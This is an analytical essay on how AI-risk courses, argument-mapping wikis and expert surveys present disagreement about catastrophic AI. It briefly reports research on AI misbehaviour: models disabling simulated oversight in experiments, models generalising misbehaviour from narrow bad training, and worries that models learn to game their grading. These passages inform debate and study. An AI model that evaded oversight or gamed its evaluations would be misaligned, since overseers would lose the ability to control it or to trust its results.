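Philosophers have disputed particular steps in the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad argues that the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself to superintelligence depends on implausible assumptions about growth. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) examines the claim that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek power and preserve itself. He finds that a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to protect those desires and keep its options open. He thinks this at best weakly supports the conclusion that superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

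These writers dispute different claims. Someone could agree with Gallow about goals and still expect very fast progress, or agree with Thorstad about speed and still fear a slow loss of control. A teacher could assign each text in the week that covers the claim it disputes. Students would probably learn more that way than from a single session on "objections" near the end of the course.

Some teachers already assign readings that let students compare views. In the first week of *The Political Economy of AI*, students read *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor, a *Science* article that treats large AI models as "cultural and social technologies", and Helen Toner's guide to unresolved debates. They read Ramani and Wang in the second week. In *Threat 1*, part of an online law casebook, a note beside Grace's counterarguments suggests making them required reading. Serious texts are available, and what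 students read depends mostly on the teacher.

The choice of required reading can also favour the sceptics. In *The Singularity and The Future*, a session of a politics course, students consider whether AI is a greater threat to humanity than nuclear war or climate change. The required reading argues that researchers should stop treating AGI as their guiding goal, while *AI 2027* is only for browsing. A student who does only the required reading may never read the worried side's argument first-hand.

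### What happens to participants' beliefs

The quality of a reading list doesn't establish whether learners end up with better beliefs. To find out, organisers would have to measure beliefs before and after a course, but they mostly report how many people they have trained and where those people now work. The before-and-after survey at Harvard covered a single public event, not a course.

Even a good survey would cover only people who chose to enrol. BlueDot says the typical applicant to *AGI Strategy* doesn't think the companies building AGI have a serious plan for making it go well. Most people who took BlueDot's original course had already read a book or some blog posts about AI safety. The Lens Academy participant was convinced that the subject mattered before joining. To apply, Barak's students had to reproduce an experiment in which training an AI model on a narrow set of bad examples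 makes it misbehave more widely, so they had worked through some of the evidence for concern before the first lecture.

People also choose whether to finish a course, which can distort measures of how it changed their views. Suppose 100 people start a course. Eighty put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and 20 sceptics put it at 5%, so the average is 17%. If all the sceptics drop out and nobody changes their mind, the average at the end is 20%. An organiser who compared the two averages would wrongly conclude that the course had made people more worried.

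An organiser with more suitable applicants than places could avoid much of this by choosing among them by lottery. Everyone in the lottery, including those who lost or later dropped out, would answer the same questions before and after the course. Asking them what share of experts holds each view would test how accurately they know expert opinion, and forecasts that can be checked within a year would give a first indication of their calibration. The results would apply only to people who want to take such a course, but they are also the people the course teaches.

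### Teaching and recruiting

Critics could say that these courses exist to recruit people, and the organisers largely agree. BlueDot Impact advertises *AGI Strategy* as a "launchpad for your AI safety career" and *Technical AI Safety* as "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Staff on the second course look for promising participants, introduce them to hiring managers and offer grants to people with projects. *About this blog* gives BlueDot's mission as building "the workforce that protects humanity". BlueDot has raised $71 million and says it has trained 12,000 people.

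Student groups and university teachers have similar but usually milder hopes. AI Safety UCI (2026), at the University of California, Irvine, presents its programme as a first step towards a career in technical safety research. Angelou thought it would be great if some of her students considered such work. Barak would consider it a great success if his graduates worked in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

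These courses are open about recruiting people, which is a reasonable aim. The field needs more people if the danger is real, and careful researchers are well placed to find out if it is exaggerated. Medical schools also hope their students will become doctors, but hardly anyone doubts that disease exists, while many informed people doubt that AI will escape human control. A course can train people for a job without settling that question, provided it tells them the question is open.

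The two aims conflict when doubt makes someone less likely to join. In *Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety*, a teacher about to give an AI safety course for the fourth time worries that students may see alignment as hopeless, and advises stressing the work already under way and how students could contribute. This advice is kind and probably good teaching, but it addresses despair, and a student who thinks the danger is overstated needs a different answer.

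BlueDot promises that participants will leave with "an opinion on which threats matter". A participant could conclude that none of the main threats matters much, and a good facilitator would welcome a careful argument for that view. But a participant who hopes for an introduction to a hiring manager has a reason to keep such doubts private.

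## Wikis that map the disagreement claim by claim

Two people can disagree about whether AI will escape human control and still agree about most steps in the argument. Critics also differ in which steps they dispute, as David Thorstad and J. Dmitri Gallow do. Contributors to a mapping wiki give each disputed claim its own entry, with the arguments for and against it. On some wikis, they also record who believes the claim and how confidently. Readers who disagree with someone can then look for the specific claim they disagree about, instead of arguing about the conclusion.

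The format should also make people's beliefs easier to revise. Newcomers who know which claim a new experiment bears on can change their estimate of that claim and leave the others alone, whereas knowing only that experts are split gives them no obvious way to use the result.

### Three premises and two readers

The research group AI Impacts publishes a breakdown of this kind in *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024). The first argument has three premises and the conclusion that AI systems will control the future in ways that are bad for people. The list gives no probabilities for the premises, so two readers could each supply their own.

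| Premise | Worried reader | Doubtful reader |
|---|---|---|
| People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own | 80% | 40% |
| People won't work out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare | 80% | 40% |
| The systems will be competent enough to gain the power to achieve their goals | 80% | 40% |
| All three, by multiplication | 51% | 6% |

The readers differ by a factor of two on each premise and by a factor of eight on all three together. Real disagreements can be much larger. The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project ended with estimates of 20% and 0.12%. If that gap came from three equal disagreements, the camps would differ by a factor of about 5.5 on each premise, such as 58% against 11%. They must either disagree sharply about something or disagree about many steps, and readers could use a good map to see which.

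Multiplying gives the right answer only if the readers rate each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

P(all three) = P(first) × P(second, if the first is true) × P(third, if the first two are true)

People who rate the premises separately may not do this. The doubtful reader might think that companies will build goal-seeking systems only if they are racing each other, and that a race would leave little time for safety. This reader might raise their estimate for the second premise from 40% to 70% if the first is true, and for the third to 80% if the first two are. The chance of all three would then be 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 22%.

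The worried reader might reason in the opposite direction. If nobody knows how to give AI systems safe goals, companies may be reluctant to let them become powerful, which is roughly Yann LeCun's point. Lowering the third premise from 80% to 75% for that case gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 48%. The gap between the two readers has shrunk from eightfold to about twofold, although neither has changed any ratings in the table.

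The two readers could even agree completely on the conclusion. If the doubtful reader thinks the three premises are either all true or all false, the chance that all three are true is 40%. The worried reader gives each premise a 20% chance of being false. If that reader thinks no two can be false at once, the chance that one is false is 60%, which also leaves a 40% chance that all three are true. Separate ratings therefore don't show how far apart two people are on the conclusion.

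One solution is to ask for the conditional estimates directly. *How I see knowledge aggregation* proposes a new mapping tool that would let users combine two claims into a third, "if B then A", and vote on that too. This is sound, but it makes more work for voters. Three claims already produce six ordered pairs, and the third premise in the table depends on two others at once.

### Arbital's claims and its missing writers

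Arbital was an attempt to build a successor to Wikipedia. Eliezer Yudkowsky designed it, and Alexei Andreev began writing the software in early 2015. They mainly wanted to explain AI safety, but thought a site devoted to it and written mainly by Yudkowsky would not be widely accepted. They concentrated on mathematics first and turned to debates in late 2016. Two of its makers promised in *Arbital as single conversational locus* (2016) that anyone would be able to see the current state of an important debate and the most relevant counterarguments.

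A claim on Arbital was a page with a single proposition that readers could vote on. Arbital's user guide described two kinds of vote. Readers gave a probability to a factual claim, such as "Vitamin D helps prevent cancer", and marked how far they agreed with a recommendation, such as that countries with unstable currencies should switch to Bitcoin. Anyone could see how the votes were spread and move the cursor over a cluster to see who had cast them. Bloggers could reuse a claim in later posts, along with its votes and discussion.

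Voting separately on probabilities and proposals would help readers record their disagreements about AI risk. On Arbital, a reader could have put the risk of extinction at 0.4% in one vote and rejected a drastic response in another. Arbital's makers also separated voting from "liking" and encouraged readers to like a well-argued post even if they thought it was wrong.

Arbital's team decided early on not to arrange arguments in a tree, with objections branching from claims and replies from objections. In *What's up with Arbital?* (2017), Andreev explained that trees are hard to read and laborious to maintain. He thought the simpler claims had been "moderately successful".

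Some of the claims on Arbital were too vague to vote on. One was that many projects would "be more useful" if they made certain changes. A user called Ted Sanders complained about it, asking whether "many" meant 5, 50 or 500, and more useful than what. Another was that claims are significantly more useful when they are unambiguous, where "significantly more useful" was defined as "at least 30% more valuable to people sharing models". Its author admitted that removing the ambiguity had been harder than expected. Sanders agreed with the sentiment but couldn't tell what would make the claim true, so he voted neutral, which would have made him seem undecided to anyone looking at the votes.

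This is a serious problem for a map of AI risk, where forecasters don't even agree on what "AGI" means.

Andreev blamed Arbital's failure mainly on a shortage of writers. People said they would love a site for better debates, but he gradually realised they imagined someone else doing the writing. In *Arbital postmortem* (2018) he described the same problem with mathematics. At its height the site had about a dozen regular writers and 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom arrived through Yudkowsky's old guide to Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities. Andreev also blamed the team for building too many features before they had users, relying too heavily on Yudkowsky's decisions, and spending too long arguing about details after they took over the design. The company closed after Andreev burned out.

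It is unclear how much of this was inevitable. Some critics pointed out that Arbital had grown by invitation, so its makers had never properly tested whether the public would contribute. Andreev conceded that the team had probably been too closed, but said they had approached keen bloggers first and would have expected less from everyone else. Wikipedia's volunteers write for strangers without much reward, but one person the team had invited to write about mathematics said he didn't want his explanations to depend on other people's pages that he hadn't checked. Splitting a subject into small linked pages makes such dependence hard to avoid.

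After the company behind Arbital closed, the LessWrong team moved the site's public pages and some of its features to LessWrong. By the time the team described the move in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), nobody could log in to the old site.

### Arguments and interviews at AI Impacts

A small group writes AI Impacts' pages, so it needs fewer contributors. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart list ten arguments for existential risk, nearly all as numbered premises with a few counterarguments. The "second species" argument, for instance, is that people dominate other animals because they are cleverer, so a cleverer AI would dominate people. One counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them.

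The list names people who probably endorse most of the arguments, and Young estimates in the notes that he has an 80% chance of being right about each person. The list doesn't name anyone who holds the counterarguments. A newcomer can therefore learn that Yoshua Bengio probably accepts the argument about catastrophic new weapons, but not which experts reject it. The counterarguments also aren't matched to premises. Two of the three objections to the argument in the table concern the second and third premises, and none is directed at the first.

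AI Impacts warns that the ten arguments on the list often share evidence or describe the same scenario in different terms. The tenth is that experts are concerned, and many of them are presumably concerned because of the other nine. Counting the arguments separately could badly mislead a reader. Someone who starts with a 1% probability of catastrophe and doubles the odds for each argument ends up with odds of 1,024 to 99, or about 91%. AI Impacts also polled readers on the arguments. In the discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one of the people behind the poll gave the dependence between the arguments as a reason not to ask how much each one should multiply the odds.

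AI Impacts also judges the arguments. In *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?* (2024), it finds the second-species argument "somewhat suggestive" but apparently not valid. Overall, it thinks the evidence points to a substantial risk, though none of the arguments is conclusive. It adds that the likelihood of hostile AI systems taking control depends strongly on how likely a reader thought it was, before hearing any argument, that a given danger could destroy the world. The three premises leave out this crux. Someone who starts with a low estimate, as the sceptics in the eight-week project did, will want much stronger evidence for every premise.

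The wiki's interviews give a better sense of why individual researchers are worried. The interviewers asked each person for a probability of extinction by 2100 and for the evidence they found most convincing. AI Impacts is more open about its choice of experts than most explainers are. It says in *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* that everyone it interviewed was concerned about AI risk and worked at least partly on reducing it. That made them experts on the evidence but also gave them an incentive to see it as strong. AI Impacts therefore asks readers to treat the interviews as evidence for the risk claims and not as an unbiased review.

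Two of the interviews show that worried people can reason very differently. In *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence* (2023), Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, puts the chance of extinction at 1–10%. He thinks the case that AI will become very powerful is strong, but that the evidence for misalignment is much less certain. He says AI systems often learn the wrong goal in training, but that current failures are easy to explain and more training data could plausibly reduce them. He saw no evidence at the time that existing systems sought power. The experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight came later and might affect some of his judgements.

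An anonymous professor who also works on alignment at a major AI lab gives a 25% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that people permanently lose power over their future. In *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, the professor says that evidence about what AI can do now matters little to their view. They expect competition to replace people with something alien in the long run, and AI to speed this up. They admit that the evidence is weaker than governments usually require for expensive policies. They are still convinced because of their own record of good calibration, the accomplished people who agree with them, and the poor quality of the counterarguments.

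A newcomer who saw only "1–10%" and "25%" would miss most of this. New experiments on misalignment might change Hilton's view a lot and the professor's very little. The professor also defers partly to colleagues, so counting the professor's view alongside theirs would count some of the same reasoning twice.

### A wiki that AI writes

Arbital's makers couldn't find enough people to write its pages, so Ozzie Gooen used AI instead. In 2025 the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit he ran, began the Longterm Wiki. Gooen relied heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to produce it. A basic page cost about $3 to $6, and a better one $10 to $30.

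The wiki's debate pages set out a case for and a case against. The wiki also lists assumptions that its critics reject, so a sceptical newcomer can see where to start arguing, and it includes a warning not to treat it as neutral. Gooen wanted it to represent roughly the typical view of longtermists, so the same perspective shapes both sides of each debate. Claude supplied many of the percentages and letter grades, and a figure without a citation may be Claude's guess.

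Such a guess could be well calibrated, but it doesn't improve opinion accuracy. On Arbital, a reader who saw a vote of 70% could find out who cast it. A percentage from Claude may not match any expert's view, and a newcomer who doesn't know its source could easily mistake it for an expert estimate.

The software both writes and revises pages. If a revision costs about as much as a basic page, someone could update 500 pages for $1,500 to $3,000, far less than a team of paid editors would charge. But a person still has to decide whether each change is an improvement, and checking 500 pages takes much longer than generating them. The software can also spread mistakes by copying a wrong figure from one page to another.

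The wiki's future is uncertain too. In June 2026, Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that he was leaving for Google DeepMind and that QURI would have no full-time staff. The Longterm Wiki was not among the three projects he said would keep running.

### What the numbers hide and who chooses the claims

Critics can fairly object that a figure such as 51% looks more exact than anyone's knowledge of AI. Defenders can reply that vague words hide the same uncertainty, and that contributors can give a range, as Hilton did. Numbers also show readers how much a particular claim matters. For example, companies already sell AI agents, so the doubtful reader in the table might now raise the first premise to 100%. The product would rise only from 6% to 16%, because the other two premises would still limit it.

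But many of the experts in Field's survey who see AI as a controllable tool would not raise it. They could say that carrying out a user's instructions isn't the same as having goals of one's own. The main uncertainty is then about what the premise means, which a range of probabilities doesn't express. Contributors would do better to define the claim first, and to split it if people read it in two ways.

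Splitting an argument into premises creates its own problem, because the number of premises affects the result. If a mapmaker divides the same argument into six premises instead of three and readers still give each one 80%, the product falls from 51% to 26%. Readers should raise their estimates when a claim becomes narrower, but they may not. A sceptical writer can therefore make almost any argument look weak by adding premises, while a worried one can combine them to make it look strong.

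Whoever writes the map also decides which claims to include. AI Impacts starts from arguments for existential risk and attaches objections to them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor might start from the claim that AI will spread slowly through society, which isn't a premise of any of the ten arguments on AI Impacts' list. Even one reader who was worried about AI risk complained that none of the listed arguments explained their own concern very well. AI Impacts does keep a separate list of sources that argue against the risk, according to the contents page of its section on *Existential risk from AI*. A critic could also write a rival map, and the claims that appeared on both would be good candidates for cruxes.

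The objection that few newcomers read maps is harder to answer. Someone with ten minutes is unlikely to spend them rating premises. Even at its busiest, Arbital had at most about 6,000 daily visits in a month across the whole site, many of them to learn mathematics. Wikipedia's article on alignment alone had about 20,000 readers in a month.

The better reply is that other writers can use the map. A teacher could check a reading list against the premises in the table, and an FAQ editor could ask LeCun which premise he rejects and print his answer beside that premise.

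## Whose opinions should an explainer count?

An editor who wants to present views in proportion to expert opinion must first decide who the experts are. Wikipedia's rule of due weight counts published sources, governments nominate the members of Bengio's panel, and AISafety.info's writers take their median risk estimate of 30% from specialists in alignment and existential risk. Other surveys cover machine-learning researchers in general, or forecasters who have done well on other subjects. The typical estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe ranges from less than 1% to 30%, depending on the group, so an explainer can report one group's views accurately and still mislead readers about what experts in general think.

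### What machine-learning researchers said in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest survey of AI researchers, which is now three years old. It covers 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. The team wrote to about 18,500 working email addresses in October 2023, and 15% of the recipients replied. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on AI risk, they kept the invitation vague and offered $50 for taking part. They looked for signs that respondents were unusual and found nothing that would change the results much. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes an earlier survey in which respondents had weaker publication records than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. Eminent researchers and company staff may therefore be under-represented in surveys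 of this kind.

Grace and colleagues asked about catastrophe in four ways. Nearly all respondents answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. They then randomly assigned respondents to one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
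| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because people can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row is the closest to a forecast of loss of control, but it and the second row can't both be right. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be a more likely cause than all of them together. The 2022 survey produced the same contradiction, with medians of 10% for the question about control and 5% for the broader one. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the wording is the most likely explanation. Perhaps the phrase about control brought a vivid scenario to mind. An editor who quoted both medians would report the survey correctly but give readers two contradictory estimates.

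Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some very unlikely events.

The forecasts of when AI will match people have the same weakness. AISafety.info's editors had already found that the survey gives 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Even the 2047 date combines two different answers. Half the respondents named the year by which they expected a given probability, and their answers implied even odds in 17 years, or by 2040. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their answers implied even odds in 34 years, or by 2057. Nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate.

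Explainers should now treat these figures as a record of past opinion. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, so opinion may have changed a lot again since. By January 2026 AI Impacts had posted a reanalysis of the 2023 answers and an FAQ about its methods, but its blog listed no results from a newer survey.

### One survey, several headlines

Estimates of the probability of extinction are skewed, because many people give a low number and a few give a very high one. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25% and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 14.4%, both the same as for the 100-year question in the table. Four of the ten give at least 10%.

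A journalist could truthfully write that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance, that researchers put the chance at one in seven on average, or that four in ten see at least a one-in-ten chance. Most readers would find the last two more alarming. If the person who said 80% had not answered the email, the mean would have fallen to 7.1%, and the median would still be 5%. The choice between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" also matters because people like round numbers, and only three of the ten gave more than 10%.

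The real survey allows similar choices. On the general question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, compared with between 41% and 51% on the three questions about extinction. Explainers have used this series of surveys in very different ways.

| Explainer | Figure in the explainer | Figure in the surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia on existential risk, mid-2024 | A majority see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from loss of control (2022 survey, 17% response rate) | Median of 10%, from 162 answers |
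| MIRI's online supplement | 48% of 738 people see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome | 48% of 559 answers in 2022; 38% in 2023 |
| Longterm Wiki | "5-14% median" from 2,788 researchers | Medians of 5% or 10%, from 2,778 researchers |
| Field | Median date of 2061 for AI that exceeds human performance | 2061 in 2016; 2047 in 2023 |

Wikipedia's editors were right to give the response rate, which few explainers do. But readers would naturally assume the majority was of everyone who replied, when only 162 people answered that question. With so few answers, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way, so the survey couldn't show whether more than half of researchers held this view. The editors also picked the question that produced the highest estimates. In late 2026, the introduction to Wikipedia's separate article on AI safety gave a median of 5% for an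 extremely bad outcome. Both statements are defensible, but they leave newcomers with different impressions.

MIRI quoted 48% in 2025, although the comparable figure from the newer survey was ten points lower and had been available for more than a year. The Longterm Wiki's range is wrong because its lower end is a median and its upper end appears to be the 14.4% mean from the 100-year question. Its number of researchers is also off by ten. Claude wrote much of that wiki, but people make similar mistakes. Field, a specialist writing about expert disagreement, gives a date that matches the 2016 survey and says that "10% answered 2026", which seems to mistake a 10% chance for a tenth of the experts.

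The median and the share of answers above some threshold describe expert opinion more accurately together than either does alone. For example, "Half of those who answered said 5% or less, and about four in ten said at least 10%" gives a newcomer some idea of the spread in one sentence.

### Specialists, academics and engineers

Field's own survey is much smaller, but it shows how opinion varies with people's jobs. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 (10%) replied. About two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. On the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, the averages were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71, in the same order.

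The gap is striking, but the group of safety researchers is very small. All nine of their average ratings are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most came through the Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to, so they may also have known each other.

Field didn't ask for the probability of a catastrophe or for a date. The closest results on timing are that 42% of respondents thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. On risk, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. An explainer that sorts experts into the worried and the dismissive leaves these people out.

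Safety specialists also disagree among themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 of them. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer found more opposition to such standard views than expected, and concluded that the field is more divided than outsiders might think.

### Forecasters

Superforecasters aren't AI experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they earned the title mostly on geopolitical questions and have tended to stay accurate over several years. In the 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.4%, against 3% for the experts. They also gave a lower chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, with a median of 1% against the experts' 6%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. So the two groups' disagreement about AI is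 partly a more general disagreement about how likely the worst outcomes are.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its June 2026 update, based on answers from April and May, covers AGI but gives no estimate for loss of control. The much-quoted date of 2050 is the experts' median if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI arriving before 2100, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

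These are forecasts of what the panel will say. The institute asked for the chance that more than half the panellists would agree that AGI exists. This is a sensible way to settle a vague question, but it is easy to misreport. In an earlier round, panellists forecast what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. The average forecast for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, and the institute presented it as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected its report. A panellist could be certain that 23% of colleagues would choose the rapid scenario while thinking there was almost no chance that most of them would.

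### What prominent researchers say now

Some well-known researchers are far more alarmed than any of these medians suggest. In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *"Sock puppets"* (2026). He worries that training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

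Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The median expert on the institute's panel gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming that it comes this century. Part of the gap comes from the panel's much stricter definition of AGI.

These statements are newer than the surveys, and the speakers know the technology extremely well. They may be early signs of a wider change in opinion. But the speakers weren't chosen to represent the field. Organisers invite famous people, and journalists prefer a warning of takeover to a remark that things will probably be fine. An explainer can use Christiano's statement to show that a leading alignment researcher holds this view, but not to show how many others do.

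### How many separate opinions are there?

A survey of thousands sounds like thousands of pieces of evidence. It is much less than that if the respondents read the same arguments and make the same mistakes. When forecasters are equally accurate, statisticians can estimate how many independent opinions a group is worth:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. If r is zero, 2,778 researchers count as 2,778 independent opinions. If r is only 0.1, they count as about ten, and a survey of 100 people would have been nearly as good, because they would count as about nine. Nobody has measured r for forecasts of AI catastrophe, but 0.1 doesn't seem high for people in one profession who follow the same news.

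Deference, or holding a belief because someone trusted holds it, raises the correlation between people's opinions. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that most people who quote a date for AGI haven't worked one out themselves. They then treat each other's dates as independent evidence, which could make them overconfident, since the dates may all come from the same ten or so people.

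Clarke followed this up by asking users of LessWrong and the EA Forum whom they deferred to on the subject, and 91 replied. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long and influential forecast. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The survey was open to anyone, and respondents may have overstated how independent their views were. At least one later suspected that the people around them had strongly influenced a view they had called independent.

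Many people named the same few forecasters, which supports part of Clarke's suspicion, but more people claimed to think independently than Clarke's post might suggest. Deferring to a good forecaster can make someone more accurate, but it becomes a problem when an editor counts the follower's view as a second opinion. If Christiano's warning persuades fifty experts who trust him, the next survey will include fifty more worried experts, though perhaps all because of the same argument.

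Shared institutions can have a similar effect. Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single community, whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They examine web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. For example, a student might join a reading group, find a career through the forums and then write papers that the next reading group assigns.

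The inclusion of forecasting on the list matters for explainers because editors often cite forecasts as an outside check on what safety researchers believe. If forecasters and safety researchers belong to the same community, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But Ahmed and colleagues describe only one community and deliberately leave parallel ones, such as AI ethics, largely aside, so their account can't show that safety researchers are more closed than other academics. Where an idea came from also doesn't settle whether it is true.

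### Are safety specialists the best judges?

Specialists in AI risk have at least studied the subject. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. A researcher can be excellent at making image classifiers more accurate without ever having thought about whether a future system would resist being switched off. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI rather than in forecasting. They also found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates of that risk.

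Critics reply that specialists may have been worried before they studied the subject, in which case they would give high estimates of the risk even if their studies had taught them nothing. Seismologists also choose their subject, but earthquake records can show when they exaggerate. No catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, so there is no similar record to show whether alignment researchers' estimates are too high or too low.

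Close social ties within the field may make this worse. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who share offices, friends and funders in a few cities and often publish on forums without formal peer review. Coefficient Giving, a large funder with ties to effective altruism, has spent more than $205 million on AI risk since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses. The article quotes a group of scientists who fear that worried researchers will over-interpret evidence of "rogue" behaviour in AI, as some researchers once over-interpreted apes' use of sign language.

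There are good reasons for some of these habits. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time when new models appear constantly. Overworked reviewers in computer science also increasingly have chatbots do their reviewing. And until recently, most academics dismissed AI risk as a fringe subject, so researchers who studied it could hardly rely on them for funding or careful criticism.

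Money explains less of the disagreement than either side sometimes claims. Nielsen points out that many worried researchers have given up fortunes they could have made building AI, and that sceptics have a stronger interest in staying alive than in getting rich. He thinks both sides sincerely start from different assumptions. This is a good answer to accusations of bad faith, but not to the worry about self-selection, since sincere people also choose their field based on what they already believe.

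Replacing the specialists with machine-learning researchers in general would only exchange one bias for another. Many of those researchers are paid to make AI more capable, and few would want to conclude that their work endangers the world. Superforecasters have less at stake, but most earned their reputations on questions about elections and wars, where the recent past is usually a good guide to the near future.

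### What could settle it

The most obvious way to judge whose opinions to count is by track record. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more, which counts in the experts' favour on AI specifically.

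The standing panel may also be expecting too little from AI. In a spring 2026 survey, the experts and superforecasters predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured just over three hours, with more than seven months of the year left.

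None of this shows who is right about loss of control. Someone can foresee rapid progress and still be wrong about whether it is dangerous, and in the 2022 tournament short-term accuracy had no relation to people's views of long-term risk. A better test would be to ask safety specialists, other AI researchers and superforecasters the same questions about how AI models will behave as well as what they will be able to do. For instance, all three groups could forecast how often next year's models will disable oversight in a standard set of tests. Editors would have good reason to give the specialists' views on loss of control more weight if they consistently predicted such results better than everyone else, and less weight if they kept predicting trouble that never came.

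Surveys of expert opinion should question the same people every year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated surveys of one panel could help show which experts respond best to new evidence. Keeping the same panel also ensures that a change in who replies isn't mistaken for experts changing their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows named forecasters for this reason. It shows that Kokotajlo and a colleague moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, which an average over a changing group could easily have hidden.

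Surveys could also test the charge of self-selection by recording students' estimates before they enter the field and again a few years later, and comparing them with the estimates of similar students who went into other work. If future specialists already put the risk at 30% before they had read much, their median would be weak evidence of what expertise teaches. It would be stronger evidence if their estimates started near everyone else's and rose as they learned, although new friends as well as new arguments could have caused the rise.

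Until someone does this, editors have no strong reason to let one group represent all experts. They can give each group's figure separately, with its date and the question asked. AISafety.info's page about expert concern could show the tournament's 3% and 0.4% beside the specialists' 30%, and note that the specialists answered a broader question.

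## Does showing disagreement help newcomers judge?

Readers who see the specialists' 30% beside the superforecasters' 0.4% may realize that the question is open and look for the reasons behind the gap. They may also decide that nobody knows anything and stop reading. Some people have encouraged that second reaction on purpose. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) points out that campaigns against research on tobacco and climate change spread misinformation by calling the science unsettled.

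Psychologists have tested parts of both views, though seldom on AI.

### Opposing comments beside the numbers

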